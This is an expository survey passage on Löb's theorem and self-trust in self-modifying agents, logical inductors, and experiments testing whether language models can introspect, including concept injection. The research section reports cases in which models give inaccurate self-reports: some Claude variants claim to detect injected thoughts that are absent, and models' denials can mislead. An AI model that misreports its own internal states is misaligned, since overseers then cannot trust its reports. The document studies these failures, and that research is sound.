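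By Gödel's theorem, outer HOL needs an extra assumption to trust inner HOL. The user must assume that a very large infinite set exists, much as HOL Light needed an extra axiom to verify its own kernel. This assumption is available only in outer HOL, so inner HOL cannot use it to trust a further copy of itself. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore also implemented model polymorphism, a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves repeatedly, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of such sets. Logicians study these assumptions widely, but HOL cannot prove them.

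### Proofs of limited length

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, so one might hope that Löb's theorem would not affect it. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for limited proofs. Let □ₙA mean that A has a proof of fewer than n characters. Suppose that p(k) is a statement about a number k, that the length limit f(k) grows fast enough with k, and that T proves:

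for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)

Then T also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. So if a theory could prove such a principle of trust for unsafe actions, it would also prove, for large enough k, that those actions were safe.

In Critch's main example, the trust is justified. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other player 0. Defecting is therefore better for each player, whatever the other does. In Critch's example, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, looks for a proof of fewer than k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

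When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. Each copy seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail. Critch reported that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists had all answered the question incorrectly at first, as Critch had too. If a short enough proof of "both copies cooperate" exists, each copy will find it and cooperate. T can prove this if-then statement from the code, so Critch's theorem supplies the proof that both cooperate. FairBot's response to the proof makes the conclusion true, whereas proving that a floodgate is safe to open does not make it safe.

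It is still unclear how large k must be. Levine lists it as an open problem how much longer the proof of A may have to be than the proof of □A → A. Critch had assumed that T can verify a proof with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the second proof's length only needs to be at most polynomial in the first's.

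A theory can prove its own reliability for one length limit at a time. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that theories such as PA can prove "0 = 1 has no proof shorter than n", and that the length of the proof grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Checking every possible proof would take far longer, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters.

The shorter method relies on a definition of truth. A consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for sentences up to a given complexity, which covers every line of a short proof. T then proves that the axioms are true, that the rules preserve truth and that 0 = 1 is false. In the same way, T can prove □ₙA → A for a particular n and A.

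This gives the reservoir agent a limited form of line 3. Pudlák also showed that the length of the proofs of consistency up to n must grow at least as fast as some power of n. Suppose that justifying trust in proofs of up to n characters takes a proof of 10n characters. An agent that can write 10 million characters could then approve a successor limited to 1 million, and that successor could approve one limited to 100,000. The agents would all use the same theory, but each successor would be limited to shorter proofs than the agent that approved it.

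### Artemov's proof of consistency

Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, uses similar definitions of truth to argue that PA can prove its own consistency, contrary to the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. The usual consistency sentence is a single claim that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov replaces it with an infinite series of claims: "0 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not encode a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

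Artemov proves the whole series with a selector proof, which *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) defines as having two parts. The selector is a procedure that constructs a PA proof for each sentence in the series, and the verifier is a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds. Given a derivation, Artemov's selector measures the complexity of its formulas, chooses a definition of truth that covers them and proves that every line is true, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1.

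PA cannot combine these results into the usual consistency sentence. Its axioms also hold in nonstandard models, which contain infinite "numbers" besides the ordinary ones. In some of these models, an infinite number counts as a proof of 0 = 1, although it encodes no derivation that a person or machine could write down. Artemov concludes that the usual sentence claims more than consistency, and that Gödel's theorem does not prevent a system from verifying its actual derivations.

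Gadsby's results make the formal part of this look less impressive. Suppose a program can check whether any given number has a certain property. Then T has a selector proof that every number has the property exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then every number has the property". When the property is "does not encode a contradiction in T", this statement becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which T can always prove, so T has a selector proof of its own consistency.

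Artemov gives an example of a trivial selector, which proves for any x that x does not encode a proof of 0 = 1. If x does encode one, the selector derives the claim from that contradiction, and otherwise it checks the claim by calculation. Artemov excludes such tricks by also requiring a genuine informal proof of consistency. But then the informal proof is the reason to believe that PA is consistent, while the formal version confirms that the proof needs no axioms beyond PA's.

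Artemov also claims that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI. The claim is reasonable for a program that checks finished proofs, but the result does not give the reservoir agent line 3. The agent can prove that, for every x, PA proves that x does not encode a contradiction. To conclude that no x encodes one, it would have to trust all those PA proofs in advance, which Löb's theorem rules out. The method also does not let an agent move to a stronger theory of the usual kind, because PA has no selector proof that PA plus its usual consistency sentence is consistent.

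### Whether an agent needs to prove its own soundness

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, argues that an agent needs reliable conclusions, not a proof of its own soundness. No reasoner can justify its methods from first principles, yet people rely on theirs. A chess program does not need to contain a statement that its rules are correct. Similarly, an agent could hold, outside its logic L, the belief that L is sound, and revise that belief if experience contradicted it. It would then accept any proof in L, whoever found it.

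In an exchange below the essay, a critic asked how this belief would affect the agent's decisions. If the parent uses the belief to approve a successor, it is reasoning in a stronger system, L plus "L is sound". It can then trust a successor that uses L, but not one that, like the parent, also relies on the extra belief. If the parent doesn't use the belief in its decision, it still can't get past line 3. The essay's author replied that the parent only needs the successor to supply valid proofs in L, whatever else it believes.

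That reply works if the successor only has to find proofs and act on them. People who trust PA can delegate work to any number of programs that use PA. But a successor that has to approve its own successor in the same way needs the extra belief too, and the sequence of weaker systems begins again. Designers could avoid this by making the proof checker permanent and letting the program rewrite everything else, but they would have to trust the checker themselves, and the program could never improve it.

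An agent could also approve successors by testing them, but *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Suppose that a program is better if it outputs 1 and worse if it outputs 0, and that the current program outputs 0. A candidate can run the test on its own code, then output 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong either way. A randomized test also cannot be right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate.

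A test can still reject every bad change if it also rejects some good ones, as a sound proof-based agent does. Moser and colleagues showed that a program can choose perfectly if it only has to compare a finite number of candidates by their scores after a limited running time. But they also constructed a series of updates in which this limited score rises every time while the true score falls. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* makes this kind of compromise by replacing exact self-verification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

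Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so agents that use probabilities may be able to avoid it. Demski and colleagues sketched some results for agents that maximise expected utility. They assumed that an agent's utility depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. An agent that chooses all its future actions at once then has no reason to modify itself, because it can choose the behaviour that the modification would produce. But they found this unsatisfying, since such an agent makes only one real decision and never has to trust a later one.

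For agents that decide case by case, they added the assumption that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good. They criticised this as a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They then tried narrower assumptions. One of these, "faith in joint argmax", requires the agent to expect that a later choice made by maximising expected utility will be at least as good as any particular action it could specify now.

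## Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to their own beliefs

An agent that reasons with probabilities can be 99% confident in its future conclusions without proving that they are all true. But ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. Suppose a reasoner wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If it is, arithmetic proves it, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, the reasoner must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. This is logical omniscience again, and I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

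### A probability function that describes itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) held a workshop on whether probabilities could avoid the paradoxes of self-reference. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936 that an expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate. Christiano and his co-authors showed that such a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities, if one accepts a very small error.

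Let P be a function that gives every sentence a probability, and let the language include a symbol for P. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* begins with the reflection principle one would like P to satisfy: P(A) lies strictly between a and b exactly when P gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < P('A') < b". No such P exists. Take a diagonal sentence G that is equivalent to "P('G') < 1":

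- If P(G) is less than 1, then P gives probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". That is equivalent to G, so P(G) is 1.
- If P(G) is 1, then P gives probability 1 to "P('G') < 1", so P(G) is less than 1.

Christiano and his co-authors kept only one direction of the principle. If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence stating this, but the reverse need not hold. Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 0.5". If P(G) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to "P('G') < 0.5" and therefore to G, which is a contradiction. If P(G) were 0.6, P would assign probability 0 to G, which is also a contradiction. The same argument rules out every value except 0.5.

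With that value, P is certain that P("G") lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower interval around 0.5. But it gives a 50% probability to the claim that P("G") is below 0.5. P's error about itself is therefore smaller than any positive number. Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a function exists.

No positive real number is as small as this error. According to *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every P of this kind gives all its weight to nonstandard models, where infinitesimal numbers exist. P also cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that it satisfies its own reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that P cannot even assign positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle.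 No program can compute P, because P separates the theorems of arithmetic from the sentences that arithmetic refutes, which no program can do in every case.

### Beliefs as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that computes probabilities and revises them each day while a theorem prover runs alongside it. On day n, for example, the prover might report every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The program should assign sensible probabilities long before the prover settles a question.

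Garrabrant and colleagues defined "sensible" by treating probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 0.5 must buy and sell shares at 50 cents. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover reports the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. From then on it gains 50 cents a day without risk.

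Informally, the logical induction criterion is that no trader who computes efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The precise version uses four definitions:

- A **trader** has a strategy for each day, which sets how many shares to buy or sell. The numbers depend on the prices up to and including that day's, and they must change continuously as the prices change.
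- A trader is **efficient** if a program can write out its strategy for day n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- A **plausible world** on day n labels every sentence true or false, respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything the prover has reported so far true.
- A trader **exploits** the prices if the value of its cash and shares, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

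A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

Plausible worlds matter because some shares never pay out. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but cannot prove or refute A, and cannot prove or refute B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover outputs "A or B", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. A reasoner that kept offering those prices would fail the criterion.

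Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It lists all efficient traders, gives each one limited budgets, and on day n combines the first n of them into a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which this large trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day in any world, so the large trader's total gain always stays below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the large trader could too, because it contains a fixed fraction of every trader and the others can lose only a limited amount.

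Garrabrant and colleagues derived many kinds of good reasoning from this one criterion. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove that it always does. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is still provable by running the program. A logical inductor learns the pattern and, by day n, gives the nth sentence a probability close to 1, however long the program would take to run. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, it also learns to give "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

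Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A logical inductor can still learn something about programs that haven't finished running, in the same way. If a program can quickly list programs that never halt, the inductor learns not to expect the nth one to halt within f(n) steps, for any computable function f. It may never become certain that the listed programs run forever.

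### What it knows about today's beliefs

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so arithmetic can describe them. On day n, the inductor can set a price for the sentence "today's price of Aₙ is between 70 and 90 cents", where Aₙ is the nth sentence in any list that a program can write out efficiently.

The introspection theorem says how accurate these prices become. Let aₙ and bₙ be the lower and upper limits in the sentence, and choose margins δₙ that shrink to zero and that a program can compute efficiently. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

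- if the price of Aₙ lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the inductor gives "aₙ < today's price of Aₙ < bₙ" a probability above 1 − εₙ;
- if the price lies outside the range from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, it gives that sentence a probability below εₙ.

With limits of 70 and 90 cents and a margin of 1 cent, the inductor eventually becomes almost certain that the sentence is true when Aₙ costs 80 cents and that it is false when Aₙ costs 40 cents. The theorem gives no guarantee at 70.5 cents, which is within 1 cent of the lower limit.

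Unlike a step-logic reasoner, a logical inductor can describe its current beliefs without a one-step delay. It sets all of a day's prices at once, including the prices of sentences about those prices. If it repeatedly charged 60 cents for a true report about the current day's price of Aₙ, a trader could check the price of Aₙ, buy shares in the report, and profit once the prover recomputed the day's prices and confirmed the report. The inductor must learn to avoid this loss.

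The theorem does not guarantee accuracy on any particular day. If every price on day 23 were set to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because one bad day cannot give a trader unlimited profits. The inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs might all be useless that day.

### A sentence about its own price

Let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ on day n is below 50 cents". Gödel's diagonal method produces such a sentence for every day. Certainty would be a mistake either way, because Sₙ is false if its price is $1 and true if its price is $0. Less extreme prices can fail too. At 40 cents, Sₙ is true and buyers gain 60 cents a share. At 60 cents, it is false and sellers gain 60 cents a share.

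Suppose a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and switch abruptly to selling at 50 cents. It would profit at any price the algorithm set. Garrabrant and colleagues excluded such traders by requiring that the amount a trader buys or sells change continuously with the price. A trader that buys 100 shares at 49 cents and sells 100 at 51 cents must therefore do neither at some price in between. In effect, each trader can respond to the price only with limited precision.

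The price of Sₙ therefore approaches 50 cents as n grows, and it comes so close that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side it is on. The inductor does not have to believe either Sₙ or its negation, so it avoids a contradiction like Montague's.

Other thresholds work the same way. The price of the sentence "my price today is below 80 cents" approaches 80 cents. A buyer at that price gains 20 cents when the sentence is true and loses 80 cents when it is false, so buyers break even overall if it is true 80% of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the proportion of days on which the sentence is true keeps returning to values close to 80%.

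After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price of Sₙ on that day and see whether Sₙ was true. The inductor can then become certain of the answer without making it false, because Sₙ is only about its price on day n.

### Trusting later beliefs

A reasoner should also expect further thought to improve its beliefs. To state this, one must specify the later day whose beliefs the reasoner should trust. On day n, a deferral function f picks day f(n). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines two conditions for such a function: f(n) must be greater than n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of f(n). The functions n + 1 and 2ⁿ both qualify, so the later day may be tomorrow or very far off.

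A logical inductor learns to make its current probability for Aₙ match the probability it expects to have, on average, on day f(n). A reasoner could do this without trusting its future beliefs. For example, it might give Aₙ a probability of 0.5 and expect that, after working out the answer, it will assign 0 if Aₙ is true and 1 if Aₙ is false. The average of its expected future probabilities would still be 0.5.

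The self-trust theorem excludes this. For any threshold p, it says roughly that if the inductor supposes it will later give Aₙ a probability above p, it now gives Aₙ a probability of at least p. In full:

expected value of (T × W) ≥ p × expected value of W, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows

Here T is 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and the inductor calculates both expected values on day n. W depends on the price of Aₙ on day f(n). It is 0 if that price is p or less, 1 if the price is at least δ above p, and it rises evenly in between. (Both p and δ may vary with n.)

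Suppose p is 0.95 and the inductor assigns a 20% chance to its later probability for Aₙ being well above 0.95. The theorem then requires it to assign a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, apart from the error, to Aₙ being true and its later probability being that high. This is possible even if its current probability for Aₙ is only 0.3.

W rises gradually because the theorem would be false if it used exact information about later beliefs. Let Bₙ be the sentence "the price of Bₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". That price will be extremely close to 50 cents, and on day n the inductor considers it about equally likely to fall on either side. If W jumped from 0 to 1 at 50 cents, Bₙ would be false whenever W was 1, so the left side would be 0. The right side would be about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When W rises gradually, it is almost 0 at a price that close to 50 cents, so both sides are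 close to 0.

The inductor is right not to trust its later self in the exact case. If it learns that the price of Bₙ will be exactly 50 cents, it can infer that Bₙ is false. Its later self will not have made that inference when setting the price.

### How this differs from provable self-trust

The reservoir agent needed to prove that whatever its theory proves is true, which Löb's theorem rules out. A logical inductor replaces proof with high probability, and its trust extends to conclusions it has reached by learning patterns. But this trust is approximate and covers only later prices in the same sequence. If the program rewrites itself to calculate prices differently, the theorem that establishes this trust does not apply to the new program.

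Even perfect trust at 99% might not be enough for the reservoir. If a successor opened a gate whenever it was at least 99% sure that doing so was safe, up to 10 of every 1,000 openings could be unsafe on average. The parent could demand a higher threshold, but it could not learn from the theorem how large the error still is on the day of the decision.

A logical inductor has similar trust in its theorem prover. If PA is consistent, an inductor for PA learns to give a probability close to 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols, for any computable function f. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that this alone is unimpressive, since a program could assume that every theory is consistent until someone finds a contradiction. But logical inductors also learn to distrust inconsistent theories. If a program can quickly write out a list of such theories, the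 inductor gives a high probability to the nth being inconsistent by about day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is very long.

However, PA can neither prove nor refute the general statement that PA is consistent, with no limit on the length of proofs, so the inductor's probability for that statement settles strictly between 0 and 1.

### Guarantees without a deadline

All these theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit, and none says when the errors become small enough to ignore. For some of them, no general answer can exist. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence A and every margin, a day after which the price of A would stay within that margin of $1 if A were provable. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by running two searches together:

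1. Look for a proof of A.
2. Look for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price of A is still too low.

If A is provable, the first search succeeds. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if A isn't provable, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA for every sentence, so no program can calculate such deadlines.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. To test a set of prices, it checks the large trader's profit under every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. 100 sentences can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways, and the algorithm may have to test a huge number of price sets before finding a suitable one. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that logical inductors had "abysmal runtime". They suggested trying a small set of fast traders in a limited subject and finding approximate prices by standard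 methods, but had not tested this.

A "day" is only a number in a sequence, so day 10 might take a second to compute and day 11 a century. Efficient traders have limited time to compute on day n, but the inductor itself needs much longer. How much longer depends on details such as the order in which it lists the traders.

An inductor could learn some facts about its own running time, because "computing the prices for day n takes fewer than g(n) steps" is a mathematical sentence. If g is easy to write down and the sentence is true every day, the inductor will come to assign it a high probability. To convert steps into seconds, it would need readings from a clock. Garrabrant and colleagues noted that some sentences could stand for the bits of a webcam image, and a designer could supply clock readings the same way.

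Even then, the inductor could not use this knowledge to meet a deadline, because it cannot choose which sentence to work on next or spend more effort on an urgent one. In Dudley's place, it would go on assigning probabilities to every sentence on its list, including those unrelated to the train.

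## Whether language models can report their internal states

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's reports about its own prices become accurate. No comparable theorem covers language models such as Claude, GPT and Llama. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, and the last layer's activations determine how probable each possible next token is. These activations are the model's internal state. When a user asks what the model is thinking, it produces the answer one token at a time, as it does for any other question. Its training text contains many descriptions of people's thoughts, so it can write a convincing description of a thought whether or not its activations contain one. Unlike 3-Lisp, a language model has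 no built-in causal connection between the words "I am thinking about bread" and the activations they are meant to describe, though training might create one.

### Accurate reports and their causes

A model can report its internal state accurately without privileged access, which is knowledge of that state that an outside observer could not get from the same inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Comsa and Shanahan had found that a model could correctly state its own temperature after writing a sentence, but other researchers showed that it was judging by the sentence's style. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when asked for a "factual" one, it reported a low temperature. A different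 model could estimate the temperature just as well from the same text.

The cause of a report also matters. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a self-report faithful if it is accurate, and grounded if the process it describes caused the report. It uses "introspection" only for reports that are both. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its own architecture.

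That example comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which adds two further requirements. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. The model must also register the state before putting it into words. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. The answer is accurate and the stimulation caused it, but the model did not register its state before producing the word.

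### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested for privileged access by examining whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In a typical question, the model is given the start of a sentence and has to predict the second character of its own continuation without first writing the continuation out. If it would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers checked the prediction by giving the model the same unfinished sentence in a separate conversation.

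They first trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both models therefore had similar evidence about the first one, but only the first could also draw on its own internal state. The accuracies below are for datasets that the researchers had kept out of this training:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own predictions | The other model's predictions |
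|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

A difference in general ability cannot explain the result, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 percentage points. The models did not show this ability without training. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself started at 32.6%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer.

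In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

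Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the Mount Fuji example, earlier layers would compute "Fuji" and later layers would extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the name of a story's main character or the length of the response, since they could not simulate a long response before producing their first token.

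The advantage also disappeared on a more useful question, whether Llama 3.1 70B would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5% accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5%. Both did much better than the 50% baseline, but Llama had no privileged access to its own tendency to change its answer. For the simpler questions, Binder and colleagues acknowledge that one could just run the model and see what it does.

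### Knowledge of grammar

An outside model might predict another model's behavior badly because the two are very different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by comparing nearly identical models. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and no extra training. Some of the OLMo models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

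For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences themselves:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model about the sentences, such as which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its prompted answers should match those probabilities better than they match a near-identical model's.

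A model's answers to questions about grammar matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models scored well by both measures, so they had not misunderstood the questions. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result, even for random strings of words where no answer was correct. Song and colleagues concluded that the knowledge a model uses to answer questions about grammar is separate from the knowledge it uses to write.

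Song and colleagues suggested that Binder and colleagues found an advantage because they trained models to predict themselves and did not control for similarity. The two results are compatible if training can create an ability that models otherwise lack, since Binder's models also did poorly before that training. Song and colleagues also accepted that larger, closed models might do better. Failing to find an effect does not show how large an undetected effect could be, so *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) puts an upper limit on the effect's size.

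### Planting a concept

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, took a more direct approach and changed a model's internal state to see whether its reports changed too. The method, called concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the activations in one layer as the model prepares to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The resulting list of numbers represents bread.
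2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Add the numbers for bread to the model's activations while asking whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning bread, and identifies the concept correctly.

The order in the last step matters because a model that has already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text. In one failed trial, the model wrote that it detected nothing, then used "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and only then reported detecting an injected thought about amphitheaters.

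Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. The released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Suppose a model detects 20 of 100 injections, denies the other 80, and correctly denies an injection in 100 control trials. All its "yes" answers are right, but 80 of its 180 "no" answers are wrong. Its positive reports are therefore good evidence about its state, but its denials provide almost none.

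The failures varied with the strength of the injection. When it was weak, the model usually failed to detect it. When it was very strong, the model rambled about the concept or produced garbled text. At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied detecting the injection while showing its effects, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected the injection and named the concept. Opus 4.1 described one injected thought as "overly intense", for example, but it may have made up that detail.

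The results also depended on how the question was asked and how the model was trained. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants, raised so many false alarms that none did better than chance. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests also claimed to detect thoughts that were not there.

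Lindsey also tested whether models consult their internal states when nobody asks them to introspect. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model apparently judged whether it had meant to say "bread" partly from its earlier activations.

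Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they do not cover the much stronger models of 2026. Outside researchers cannot repeat the tests on Claude because they cannot alter its activations, so they have used open models instead.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. Lindsey checked this by asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this bias fully explained the apparent detections of a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. An injection made the model more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater.

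Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When a concept was injected, both models detected the injection far more often than they identified the concept. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and named the right concept in 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%.

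Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The others also tended to be pleasant, concrete words, whatever the researchers had injected. If a model had partly identified an injected thought about bread, it might have guessed a related word, such as "cake". Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. Some guesses are right because the injection makes the model more likely to say the injected word.

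If so, some interventions should affect naming more than detection. Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the concept word earlier in the conversation. At the layers where this helped Qwen most, it raised correct naming by 17.7 percentage points and detection by 11.4. When they stopped the injection just before the model began its answer, correct naming fell sharply.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, a 2026 study of models with a different architecture, shows that a model can name an injected concept without having detected anything. The researchers wrote the beginning of the answer, which stated that the model had detected an injected thought, so the model had to supply only the word and didn't have to decide whether there had been an injection. The injected word was the top prediction for 49 of 101 concepts in Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 in Nemotron.

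Some of Qwen3-235B's detections may also reflect suggestibility. At many layers, it claimed to detect thoughts injected into another model as often as thoughts injected into itself. Even at a layer and injection strength where this problem was small, it claimed in 29% of its answers to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found that, at this layer and strength, it detected injections into itself more often than their control questions could explain.

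*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that models have some access to the content of their internal states. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters. The model reported only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers also carried more information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, 1.05 bits compared with 0.61. Identifying nine equally likely concepts perfectly would give about 3.17 bits.

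Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection could produce this information by making a word more probable, without the model recognising a thought. But both teams found that a model's denials can be misleading, because its middle layers often contained a signal favouring "yes" that the later layers weakened before the model answered.

### Whether detecting something unusual is introspection

A model that reports an injected thought might have detected a change to its activations, or only that something about the conversation was odd. Lindsey's trials could not separate these explanations, because trials with an injection had both the change and the oddity, and trials without one had neither. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the researchers told the model in text that it was obsessed with a concept but left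 its activations alone.

When the only answers were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but they also frequently reported injections in the gaslight trials. With "manipulated text" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen3 mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers and failed with three. Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported an injection in the first place.

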